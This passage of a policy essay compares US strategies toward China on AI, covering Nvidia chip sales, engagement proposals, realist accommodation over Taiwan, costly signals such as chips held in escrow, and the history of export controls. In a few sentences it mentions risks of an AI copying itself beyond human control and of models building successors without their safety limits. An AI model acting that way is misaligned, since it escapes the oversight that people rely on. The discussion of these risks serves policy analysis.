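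Caputo and Curi (2026) report in Axios that Huang largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling weaker chips protects national security. By November 2026 Lutnick had few allies left. By their account, he was the only senior official at an Oval Office meeting who opposed new curbs on companies that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He said the curbs would start a trade war. Huang resigned a week later, after admitting to an affair that led to allegations of a security risk. His temporary replacement, Colette Kress, then said that Nvidia would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The board brought Huang back after 11 days. Analysts quoted in *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift over China chip curbs* (2026) expect his return to widen the gap between the White House and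 an incoming Congress that wants tighter controls.

### Why Chinese buyers might leave anyway

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) answered the dependence argument in *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (Just Security, September 2025). She accepts that leaving CUDA is costly but doubts that the cost will hold Chinese companies for long. Egan compares a chip to a generator. The maker of a generator has no control over it after the sale, unlike a power company, which can raise its prices or cut off the supply. The owner can run the generator alongside other machines and replace it later. Likewise, a Chinese company can train models on Nvidia chips now, add Chinese software, and switch to Chinese chips when they are good enough.

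Egan's best evidence comes from American laboratories. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips, then moved most of its computing to chips designed by Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind also switched from Nvidia chips to Google's own. Neither company had a political reason to switch, whereas Chinese laboratories have one. DeepSeek was still training on American chips when she wrote, but it was already adapting its software to run finished models on Chinese ones. Huawei was trying to make CUDA work with other companies' chips.

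When Patel raised the American examples, Huang replied that switching takes an enormous amount of work and that most people don't want to do it. He is probably right about most customers. But the few companies that train frontier models matter most for security, and they have engineers who can do the work. Lock-in is more plausible for the many smaller developers who build on other people's tools, and Huang's point about world markets depends mainly on those developers.

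Patel also asked how Huang could claim both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China and that China would build the same AI without Nvidia. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. His two claims are compatible, but together they weaken his case. Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips because they can do more with them, so a stronger preference means that the sales do more to improve Chinese AI. CNAS's *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026) cites an estimate that China could buy twice as much AI computing power in H200s as it can produce at home.

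Huang thinks this matters little, because China already has enough compute for the uses that worry Patel, such as finding flaws in American software. He said China has plenty of electricity and can link many weaker chips together. That is hard to reconcile with Chinese researchers' complaints of a shortage. Patel was also concerned about any extra compute, not just the amount needed to reach some threshold, because more compute lets a laboratory train a somewhat better model and run more copies of it.

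Huang describes AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom and applications at the top, and says the United States should win all five layers. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that winning one layer can make another harder to win, because Chinese companies would use American chips to compete with American models and applications.

Several critics would rent computing power to China instead of selling it chips. CNAS's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), which RAND first published, argues that renting would keep the American advantage in chips permanently, while selling gives up leverage. The owner of a rented chip can cut off a customer, as Egan's power company can. Many hawks object to renting too, since Anthropic counts remote access to foreign data centres among the reasons Chinese models have stayed close to American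 ones.

### Beijing's drive for self-reliance

Huang's mechanism works only if Chinese companies choose their own chips, but the Chinese government can overrule them. Xi Jinping backed efforts to replace Nvidia long before Washington restricted its exports, according to a commentary from CNAS (2025). Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting, and Beijing then told large technology companies to stop ordering the H20, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*. Trump lifted the ban on the H200 in January 2026, but months later Lutnick testified that no sale was final, according to The Washington Times. Graylin thinks this was because Beijing wanted to keep the market for its own chipmakers, even though the H200 was perhaps twice as good as anything Huawei made.

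These refusals suggest that Huang is partly right about the mechanism. Beijing would have little reason to turn away better chips unless it believed buying them would weaken its own industry. But if Beijing believes this, it will limit its purchases, and the United States will not get the dependence it wants. China may also buy only as many American chips as it needs while it builds substitutes. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls this a two-pronged approach and argues that looser controls make it easier. Chinese officials know Washington could cut off supplies again at any time, so a pause in the controls gives them no reason to stop subsidising domestic chips.

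The history before the controls is more favourable to Huang. When Nvidia's chips were freely available, the company held a very large share of the Chinese market despite Beijing's wish to replace it. Huang's argument would fail if Chinese companies with good access to Nvidia chips moved their software to Huawei as fast as companies without it. Egan's would fail if Huawei still had few customers after years of steady Nvidia sales, and Chinese laboratories were still writing for CUDA. Neither argument could be tested this way after 2022, because Washington has repeatedly changed its rules and Beijing has interfered with purchases.

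A more modest commercial argument avoids the problem of lock-in. China processes about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and the 2025 decision to allow H20 sales was part of a deal in which Beijing eased its limits on exporting them, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. On this view, the United States can trade chips for goods it needs now, and it doesn't matter whether China still wants the chips in ten years. The argument fails only if Beijing stops valuing the chips, but its refusal of the H200 suggests that they are already losing value as a bargaining tool.

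### Dangers that both countries face

When Patel asked how to stop China from using Nvidia chips for cyberattacks, Huang said American and Chinese researchers should talk and agree on what not to use AI for. Graylin and Triolo's main reason for engagement is to reach that kind of agreement.

Advocates of engagement start from dangers that would exist whichever country led in AI. Terrorists could use it to make a biological weapon, hackers could use it to break into banks and power grids, and developers in either country could lose control of a system. Graylin worries most about hackers and terrorists, because they often don't fear retaliation as governments do. Chinese officials describe some of the same dangers. The AI safety framework that Beijing updated in September 2025 covers the risks of AI helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and of AI copying itself beyond human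 control.

Graylin argues that neither country can manage these dangers alone. His example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He says it has only 93 million parameters and can run on a laptop, so limits on powerful chips will not keep such tools from a determined group. The group would still need a machine to turn its design into a real molecule, and Graylin says these machines all come from China or the United States. Manufacturers in both countries could stop the group by making their machines reject dangerous designs, but if only the American ones did so, the group could buy a Chinese machine.

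Safeguards on AI models have the same weakness. An American company can train its model to refuse questions about weapons, but this achieves little if people can download an equally capable Chinese model that answers them. Triolo notes that some advanced Chinese models lacked the protections that companies such as Anthropic build in.

He and Graylin then argue that excluding China destroys the contacts needed to agree on such measures. Triolo's example is a 2025 meeting in Singapore that drew up research priorities for AI safety. Chinese academics and safety researchers came, but no leading Chinese AI company did. Washington had blacklisted several Chinese AI organisations, which made it harder for them to attend international conferences. Triolo also cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

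The argument is weakest where it ties talks on AI safety to chip sales. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 while American chip controls were still in force, so governments can talk despite the controls. Triolo's evidence is about companies and experts, and Washington could help these groups meet by exempting safety conferences from its blacklists, without selling China any chips.

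### The Stag Hunt

Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* blames part of the problem on officials in Washington treating the contest as a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Countries meet repeatedly and can respond to what they see, so Graylin recommends tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. He calls this mathematically optimal, which is too strong, since no strategy for the repeated game is best against every opponent. Tit-for-tat also works badly when one side cannot see what the other has done, and companies can hide much of their work on AI.

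Graylin prefers to model the commercial side of AI as a game called the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together and eat for a month, or each can catch a hare alone and eat for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, nobody gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. With Graylin's numbers, the stag is the better choice if the chance that the other hunter will join is above about one in four.

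In his comparison, the stag is superintelligence, which the United States is chasing alone, and the hares are practical AI, which China is putting into factories and hospitals. He wants both countries to concentrate on practical AI first and pursue superintelligence together once they understand the risks better. But this assumes that one country cannot achieve superintelligence alone. Aschenbrenner and others who favour a race believe that it can, and that it would then hold a decisive strategic advantage.

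The stakes also differ. A hunter whose partner stays away misses a meal, but a country that held back while its rival built superintelligence might lose much more, so it would need far better odds than one in four before relying on its rival to cooperate. Graylin partly accepts this, since he says national security is closer to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What the cooperative camp proposes

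The proposals differ most in how much the two governments would have to trust each other. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which does not depend on trust. He would have the United States walk away if Beijing only wanted concessions on chips.

In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) proposes that the two countries share the science of AI safety, such as ways to test models and analyse accidents, while each keeps its own laws. He cites the precedent of American and Soviet laboratories, which worked together during the Cold War to protect nuclear material and make reactors safer.

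Graylin wants hotlines so that neither government mistakes a terrorist's cyberattack for an attack by the other. He would also have the two governments warn each other about flaws they find in banks and power grids, which requires more trust because military hackers could use the same information. He would limit export controls to military uses and weapons of mass destruction. His most ambitious idea is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Countries would build one very capable model together, and companies would adapt it for their customers.

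Triolo concentrates on institutions. He proposes creating a permanent channel for Washington and Beijing to discuss advanced AI, and reviving the international process that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. He would also bring Chinese companies into the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body where leading developers discuss safety. He suggests that Washington could relax its controls on chips for inference to build confidence. He wants the whole industry to eventually move to open-weight models so that each country can see what the other has built.

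This last proposal conflicts with the rest of the argument. If hackers and terrorists are the main shared danger, publishing the most capable models gives them what they need, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Graylin has the same difficulty, because he praises open Chinese models for spreading AI widely but also wants to keep powerful tools from people who would misuse them.

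### How this differs from the older hope

American supporters of trade in the 1990s expected contact to make Chinese society more liberal, and some expected it to change the government too. The argument for cooperation doesn't depend on either change. It assumes that the Communist Party will stay in power and, like any government, will want to avoid an engineered epidemic or an AI that nobody controls. American and Soviet leaders made arms agreements on a similar basis. The dependence argument is closer to the older trade policy. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* compares it to business leaders' claims decades ago that a foothold in China would make American technology the standard there.

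The cooperative argument would fail if Beijing did not share these fears, and the evidence that it does is mixed. China has adopted AI laws more aggressively than the United States, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, and Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that officials had checked more than 700 models before their release. But those checks also cover political messages. They show that the party wants to control what AI tells Chinese citizens, which is different from fearing that people will lose control of AI. Sheehan's condition is a better test, because a government that feared losing control of AI would accept useful safety measures even if it got no chips in return.

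The argument would also fail if one country could protect itself by staying ahead. In 2026, Anthropic held back the general release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and let selected American companies repair their systems first. Patel told Huang that Americans would not have had this time if a Chinese laboratory had reached that level earlier. Graylin replies that such leads are short, citing reports that unauthorised people had already gained access to Mythos and tests in which a publicly available OpenAI model matched its hacking ability. But even a few months can be enough to fix the most important flaws. A lead helps much less against a danger that no software update can remove, such as an engineered virus, or against a Chinese laboratory losing control of its own system.

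Beijing's drive for self-reliance weakens this argument less than it weakens Huang's, because two countries can maintain a hotline even if their supply chains are separate. But it does affect what Washington can offer. Graylin warns that the United States will have less leverage in future negotiations as the two industries separate, and Triolo's offer of inference chips would mean little to a government that no longer wanted them.

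## The case for realist accommodation

Graylin sees America's shrinking leverage as a reason to negotiate soon. Accommodationists think that leverage will shrink whatever Washington does, because China has grown too strong for the United States to lead Asia as it once did. They would adjust American aims to China's strength before the two countries fight over who leads Asia. Their main texts date from 2012 to 2015 and concern territory, navies and alliances, so applying them to AI takes a good deal of inference.

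### Sharing power in Asia

In *The China Choice* (2012), the Australian strategist Hugh White gives the United States three options. It can try to preserve its leadership in Asia, withdraw and let China try to dominate, or stay on new terms that allow China a larger role. White thinks most Americans consider only the first option because they assume China will lead Asia if the United States doesn't. He expects neither country to be able to lead for the next few decades, since each will be strong enough to stop the other. If either tries anyway, he expects a long and expensive rivalry, with a real risk of a war that nobody could win.

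When Nixon met Mao Zedong in 1972, China's economy was less than one-twentieth the size of America's, and Beijing accepted an unequal relationship because it had little choice. White argues that Chinese leaders always regarded this as temporary. They now want China to regain its standing as a great power, and he doesn't expect them to give this up even to avoid a war. He adds that the balance is shifting because of China's growth rather than American failure, so better American domestic policy would not reverse it.

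White's alternative is a "concert", a standing agreement among Asia's great powers that none of them will try to dominate. Members would accept each other's political systems as legitimate and unite against any member that tried to control another. They could arm themselves, but not heavily enough to threaten another great power's independence. China would have to give up its hope of leading Asia and accept a strong American presence there indefinitely, while the United States would have to treat China as an equal.

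Charles Glaser explains why concessions might make war less likely. Theories of bargaining predict that war is more likely when a country's territory and influence fall far short of its power, because it then has more to gain by fighting. In his 2015 article, Glaser describes three ways in which giving up territory can help. It can satisfy a rival that wants only that territory, make the rival feel safer (for example, by removing forces that threatened it), or end an arms race over the territory that was making both countries less secure.

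Whether a concession is worth making depends on what the country gives up. Glaser assumes that the United States will stay in Asia, and he considers peace between the region's major powers, backed by the alliances with Japan and South Korea, a vital American interest. He sees Taiwan as a real but secondary interest. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of its homeland and has said it would fight to prevent the island's independence.

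### Glaser's trade over Taiwan

The Taiwan Relations Act provides for US sales of defensive weapons to Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people, and Washington has implied that it would defend the island against an unprovoked attack. Under Glaser's "grand bargain", the United States would end that commitment. In return, China would peacefully settle its disputes over islands and waters in the South and East China Seas on fair terms, and officially accept America's alliances and forces in East Asia for the long term.

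The trade would remove the most likely cause of a large war and one of China's main reasons for distrusting American motives. Glaser also expects it to ease competition at sea. Much of China's oil comes by ship from the Persian Gulf, through waters the US Navy controlled when he wrote. China fears a blockade during a war over Taiwan, so it builds ships and missiles to contest those waters, and the United States responds in kind. Two navies cannot control the same waters at once, so better weapons or technology cannot solve the problem. If the two countries no longer had to plan for a war over Taiwan, control of the sea would matter less to both.

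Glaser also uses the concessions asked of China as a test of its aims. The disputed islands are tiny. The Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu, cover about seven square kilometres, and the features of the Spratlys cover about five. If Beijing refused to compromise over them even to gain a free hand on Taiwan, Washington would learn that Chinese policy was very rigid or that China wanted much more than Taiwan. Demanding concessions would also show that the United States was not simply retreating.

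Beijing might also refuse because it sees the proposal as asking China to accept American hegemony in the region. *The Taiwan Problem* (2015), a critique in The Diplomat, describes it that way, although Glaser asks for less. In 2014 a senior Chinese general called the American alliance system "an antiquated relic of the Cold War".

Glaser rejected giving up the commitment without a deal, because China's conduct had become more assertive and its leaders might take the concession for weakness. He called this a close decision and thought a one-sided concession might have been the best policy before about 2008. He also kept it as a fallback if negotiations failed. That fallback is hard to reconcile with his test, because if a Chinese refusal is evidence of large ambitions, it also makes a one-sided concession more dangerous.

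The people of Taiwan would bear the greatest risk. Glaser accepts that Chinese rule could end their democracy and personal freedoms, and argues that a country should put its own security first when the danger is serious. Someone can accept everything he says about the risk of war and still think it wrong to expose Taiwan's people to that loss.

### Smaller steps

In *Meeting China Halfway* (2015), Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist then at the US Naval War College, proposes that the two countries reach compromises gradually through "cooperation spirals". One country makes a small concession, the other responds, and the steps grow as trust builds. Each spiral has ten steps, five for each country, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute. A favourable Cato Institute review, also titled *Meeting China Halfway*, outlines the spiral for Taiwan. China would reduce its military threats and let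 Taiwan play a larger part in international affairs, while the United States would end arms sales to Taiwan and encourage talks on the island's final status.

Goldstein says he is a realist who cares about where forces are, not about friendly words. In Just World Educational's interview *The U.S.-China Relationship with Dr. Lyle Goldstein and Helena Cobban* (2020), he estimated that a war over Taiwan would probably kill tens of thousands of Americans and perhaps hundreds of thousands of people in all. He added that no nuclear strategist could promise such a war would stay conventional.

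If the two countries make concessions in small steps, either can stop when the other doesn't respond. But matching steps are hard to find. Goldstein points out that the United States has large forces in Japan and South Korea, while China has no bases in Mexico or Canada to give up in exchange. Glaser identifies a worse problem with a staged version of his own bargain. Early steps could lead to war if they persuaded Taiwan to declare independence while it still expected American help, and also persuaded Beijing that no help would come.

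### From Taiwan to AI

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published in January 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They favour a grand strategy of restraint, meaning fewer military commitments abroad and more reliance on diplomacy and trade. In their view, a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it were large enough to undermine American security, and nuclear deterrence makes that unlikely. They would therefore invest in AI at home and use less punitive trade measures against China. Aschenbrenner and others who expect AI to provide a decisive strategic advantage would reply that sufficiently advanced AI could defeat the nuclear deterrent too.

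That essay deals with what the United States should fear from Chinese AI. China's possible fears of American AI are just as important, but the older texts support only an inference about them. Glaser argues that a country is safer when its rival feels safer, and White's concert would forbid forces that threaten another great power's independence. If American superintelligence could disarm China or bring down its government, both principles would require Washington to reassure Beijing about how it would use that power. This matters only if Chinese leaders believe such AI is possible. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects them to watch American progress closely, but notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical of large language models than their American counterparts.

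In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how such reassurance could work. They use "restraint" more narrowly than Lonergan and Jensen do, to mean a decision not to threaten the survival of other countries even if AI made that easy. Their argument rests on American self-interest, because a government that expected to lose its independence might start a preventive war, and the United States would suffer badly even if it won. They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with other policies, not that it is the best one. Their proposals don't require Washington to accept China as an equal, so a hawk who wanted to build superintelligence first could adopt them.

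### Making a promise believable

Even a government that planned to dominate China would promise not to, because the promise might prevent an early war. Beijing therefore has reason to ignore any promise that requires no sacrifice from the United States. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the United States makes the sacrifice.

| Signal | When the United States pays | Example | Would it hold back a government that wants to dominate? |
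|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Yes, if the penalty is larger than the gain |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty | No |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Yearly spending on the same work | No |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Valuable assets that a third country holds | Yes, if the loss is larger than the gain |

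The last column follows from comparing payoffs. Let *V* be what an aggressive government would gain from domination and *m* the cost of the signal. If the government has tied its hands, it gets *V* − *m* by breaking the promise and zero by keeping it, so it keeps the promise when *m* is at least as large as *V*. If the cost is sunk, it gets *V* − *m* by dominating and −*m* by holding back, so it always does better by dominating. A sunk cost doesn't reveal the government's intentions either, because an aggressive government gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war and will therefore bear at least as large a cost to look peaceful.

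Patell and Guest identify two problems that advanced AI makes worse. One is the "power shift" problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may look small to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Other governments might no longer be able to punish that country, and American voters might not object if their government broke a promise to an adversary.

The "type shift" problem is that intentions change. An election can bring in more aggressive leaders, or the same leaders can become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. China would lose *c* from a preventive war and *V*<sub>B</sub> from American domination. It does better by waiting only if *p*, the chance that a peaceful American government turns aggressive, is at most *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. For example, if domination would be ten times as bad as the war, China will wait only if it thinks that chance is at most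 one in ten. This limit applies when the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government. A large enough penalty would restrain both peaceful and aggressive leaders, so it would also partly solve the type shift problem.

The United States could also try to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It could build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. China would have to check the systems it knew about and satisfy itself that no secret ones existed. A system with no dangerous skills might still do research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without those limits.

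### Chips held abroad

Their most concrete proposal is an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable until both sides have kept an agreement. The United States would put a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control. American developers would keep using the chips over a network, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Because the chips would remain usable, the United States would never need them back. If it deposited cash instead, it could wait until the money was returned and then attack.

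The escrow works best when China is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The same illustrative limit means that Beijing would accept at most a one in ten overall risk of Washington gaining the advantage and abusing it. If Beijing were sure the United States would gain the advantage, it would need enough assurance from the escrow to believe that the chance of abuse was at most one in ten. If it put the chance of the advantage at one in four, it could accept a four in ten chance that Washington would abuse the advantage once it had it. A modest deposit might be enough to bring the chance of abuse that low. The escrow might also be needed for only a few years, until China caught up.

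The arrangement works worst against an overwhelming American lead. A country with superintelligence might care little about losing chips that would be precious today. It could also try to take them back by force, although it would have to attack the host and China at the same time. If most of its compute stayed at home, losing the rest might not restrain it at all. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement now. A host independent of Washington might also let Chinese companies use the chips, which American export controls are meant to prevent.

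An earlier American offer failed partly because the United States was so far ahead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other, according to a study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). If AI follows the same pattern, rivals will find it easiest to reassure each other when they are nearly equal, which is also when they least need reassurance.

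### How accommodation differs from engagement

Accommodation doesn't depend on China becoming friendlier or more liberal. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, says White doesn't engage in "wishful thinking" about China becoming a contented "responsible stakeholder" in the existing order. Glaser would accept China's political system as legitimate, but after a bargain he would send more forces to defend Japan. He recommends a mix of cooperation and competition whenever a rival's motives are unclear.

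Realist accommodation does not need Huang's chip sales or Graylin's joint work on shared dangers, as long as each country respects the other's most important interests.

This approach could, by inference, keep some export controls, since Glaser's mixed policy allows the United States to withhold technology that would help China attack American forces or allies. The approach fits poorly with controls meant to keep China permanently behind, because these would suggest to Beijing that Washington will never accept it as an equal. The two kinds of control are hard to separate in practice, because the same chip can train AI for a weapons system or a hospital. Lonergan and Jensen lean toward looser controls, partly because China has shown that it can retaliate by withholding minerals.

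### The charge of appeasement

Critics compare accommodation to the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, only to be at war with him a year later. The Belfer Center's *Time for a U.S.-China Grand Bargain*, a summary of Glaser's article, concedes that Munich gave accommodation a bad name. Glaser answers that concessions fail against a state with unlimited aims but can satisfy one that wants something specific. The Cato Institute's review gives a more favorable example. Around 1900 Britain gave way to a rising United States, which became a lasting ally, but confronted a rising Germany and fought it in two world wars.

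Neither example shows which kind of state China is. Goldstein pointed out in 2015 that China had no foreign military bases and had not used large-scale force in more than thirty years. China opened a base in Djibouti two years later. One base is weak evidence of a plan to dominate, but it shows that a rising power's past restraint is a poor guide to what it will do once it is stronger.

A more specific objection comes from the Taiwan specialists Nancy Tucker and Bonnie Glaser, who argued that Beijing would conclude that pressure works on a weaker United States. Charles Glaser agrees that a country can draw lessons from one dispute about another when the two are similar, and these disputes are all in East Asia. His solution is to demand Chinese concessions in return. But China could take back its concessions later, when it is stronger and has less to lose by breaking the bargain. He replies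 that a China with limited aims would have no reason to do so. That is true, but whether China's aims are limited is the question in dispute. He would also keep enough forces in Asia to protect America's allies if the bargain failed. That would limit the damage to the United States, but it would not restore Taiwan's freedom if China had already taken the island.

Reassurance about AI is easier to defend against this charge, because the United States would give up only the ability to destroy other countries' independence, and no third country would lose its freedom. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. They warn that adversaries could use the prospect of war to demand further promises, and suggest agreeing only to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty.

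### Allies

If the United States abandoned Taiwan, Japan might doubt that Americans would fight for Japan. Tucker and Bonnie Glaser thought this could deal "a fatal blow" to the alliance. Charles Glaser thinks the fear is exaggerated, because American interests are much greater in Japan than in Taiwan, US and Japanese forces work closely together, and the commitment to Japan does not provoke China the way the commitment to Taiwan does. He expects a stronger China to make Japan value the alliance more, and he would station extra forces in Japan to remove any doubt.

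Japan could also respond by building nuclear weapons. Glaser mentions this only briefly. White's concert seems to require it, since Japan would have to be a great power in its own right. Accommodationists also disagree about American forces in Japan. Goldstein wants fewer because he thinks the alliance itself now alarms China. His plan would reassure Beijing more than Glaser's would, but it would give Tokyo more reason to look for other protection.

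Smaller countries have a different complaint. According to The Strategist, White's scheme would have the great powers settle matters among themselves, without middle powers such as Australia. The Diplomat's *Why a U.S.-China ‘Grand Bargain’ in Asia Would Fail* (2012) calls it a mistake to concede a sphere of influence to Beijing. Goldstein openly accepts such spheres in Southeast Asia, with the mainland countries closer to China and the maritime ones closer to the United States, and argues that this would make the region more stable. But countries inside a great power's sphere have less say over their own policies, and many Southeast Asian countries have spent decades avoiding a choice between China and the United States.

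### Taiwan's chip factories

In his 2015 article, Glaser judges Taiwan's military value mainly by its location. He finds that Chinese control of the island would help Chinese submarines get to deep water and make American aircraft carriers somewhat less effective, but would not greatly extend China's military reach. He does not discuss chips, the main input for which American AI now depends on Taiwan's factories. A concession that looked tolerable in 2015 could therefore give Beijing control over that supply.

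Taiwan's chip factories count against the trade by Glaser's own standards. He warns that giving up territory is dangerous when it gives a rival wealth or critical resources it could use to make further demands. The factories also create a conflict within the restraint camp. Lonergan and Jensen want the United States to build its partnerships around countries that supply what AI needs, and they name Taiwan among the producers of chips that Americans cannot easily make at home.

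The older texts don't address the problem, so accommodationists' possible replies have to be inferred. The most important is that a war would probably stop the factories whoever won it, so a policy that makes war less likely also protects the chip supply. This is persuasive if the bargain prevents a war. But China might attack because the United States had promised to stay out, and the factories could be lost anyway.

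Another reply is that China could not run the captured factories for long, because they depend on foreign equipment and on engineers who might leave. The United States and its allies could also cut off parts and servicing. That would keep China from gaining much, but American companies would still lose their supply.

A third option is for Washington to delay the trade until factories elsewhere could replace Taiwan's, or to make continued chip exports part of the deal. Glaser himself warned that relations may worsen during a delay, making a bargain harder to reach. A promise to keep exporting chips would depend on a stronger China choosing to keep its word, a problem he tried to address in 2015.

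## Chips and chipmaking machines: what each approach would allow and what Washington has done

Taiwan's factories matter so much because China cannot yet make comparable chips in large numbers, and since 2022 Washington has used regulations to try to prevent it from doing so. Washington has had to decide four things: whether China may buy the best AI chips, whether it may buy chips like the H200, whether it may buy chipmaking machines, and whether its companies may remotely use chips in other countries' data centres.

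| Decision | Confrontation | Engagement | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation | Refuse (stated) | Hold back the newest (stated) | Refuse if they would help China attack US forces or allies (inferred) |
| H200-class chips | Refuse (stated) | Sell (stated) | Sell to civilian buyers (inferred) |
| Chipmaking machines | Refuse (stated) | Sell for civilian production (inferred) | Sell, except for military production (inferred) |
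| Remote access | Restrict (stated) | Allow (inferred) | Allow, with checks for military use (inferred) |

Accommodation's positions are all inferred, since its main texts predate the controls. Engagement's position on chipmaking machines follows from Graylin's wish to limit export controls to military uses. Huang's argument weighs against selling the machines, since better ones would help Huawei. Some opponents of chip sales also disagree with their own camp on remote access, since they would rather rent chips to China than sell them.

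### The controls of 2022 to 2024

Washington had aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips until September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first broad restrictions on AI chips for China.

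The rule scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processed. Exporters needed a licence for a chip that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, scored 4,992 and could exchange data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS reviewed licence applications under a presumption of denial.

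The same rule covered chipmaking. American companies needed a licence to supply almost anything to a Chinese factory that made advanced processors or memory. American citizens and residents needed one to work for such a factory, which mattered because the machines require constant expert maintenance. Chinese factories could still buy from Dutch and Japanese firms, although the Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of some of the next most advanced machines.

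Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly the same processing power as its standard products. In October 2023 BIS responded by dropping the test of link speed. It also added a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip, to stop buyers getting around the limit by combining many small chips. The revision extended the licence requirement to buyers in many other countries whose parent companies were headquartered in China.

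Nvidia then designed the H20. By BIS's measure, it has only about 15 percent of the processing power of the H100, the company's leading chip at the time, but its memory is faster. That makes it much better at inference than its processing power alone would make it. A model generates its answer one piece at a time and must read its parameters from memory for each piece, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer.

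In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors, and to two dozen more types of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 companies to the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Some of the new rules applied to machines made abroad with American technology, but BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that it expected to keep adequate controls of their own. A month later the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

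### From the H20 to the H200

The second Trump administration began by tightening the controls. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, and the company warned investors that it could lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. The administration reversed that decision in July, for the reasons Lutnick gave and as part of the rare earths deal. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

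In September BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms. China answered in October with broad new limits on exports of rare earths. After Trump and Xi met later that month, both governments suspended these measures for a year. Washington had introduced the controls to keep its lead, but it was now trading some of them for Chinese concessions.

Trump went further in December, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 scores 15,832 by BIS's measure, nearly seven times as much as the H20 and more than three times the original limit. Trump excluded the Blackwell generation, whose B200 chip scores about 36,000.

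In January 2026 BIS wrote this into its licensing policy, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits admit the H200 but exclude the B200. Exporters had to show sales to China would not delay American orders, and for each product they could send China at most half as much computing power as they sold to US customers. Buyers had to show they had safeguards against misuse, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips before they went to China.

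The testing also gave the government a way to collect money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips sent to the United States for testing count as imports. Washington put a 25 percent tariff on them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Neither Pottinger nor Huang had asked for the tariff. It does not reduce any danger the chips pose to the United States, and by raising their price it weakens any effect the sales have in keeping China dependent.

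Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But Beijing restricted imports of the H200 and withheld approval for large shipments, which left about 600,000 of the chips in storage in Hong Kong in November. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000 in the preceding months. Even so, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25.

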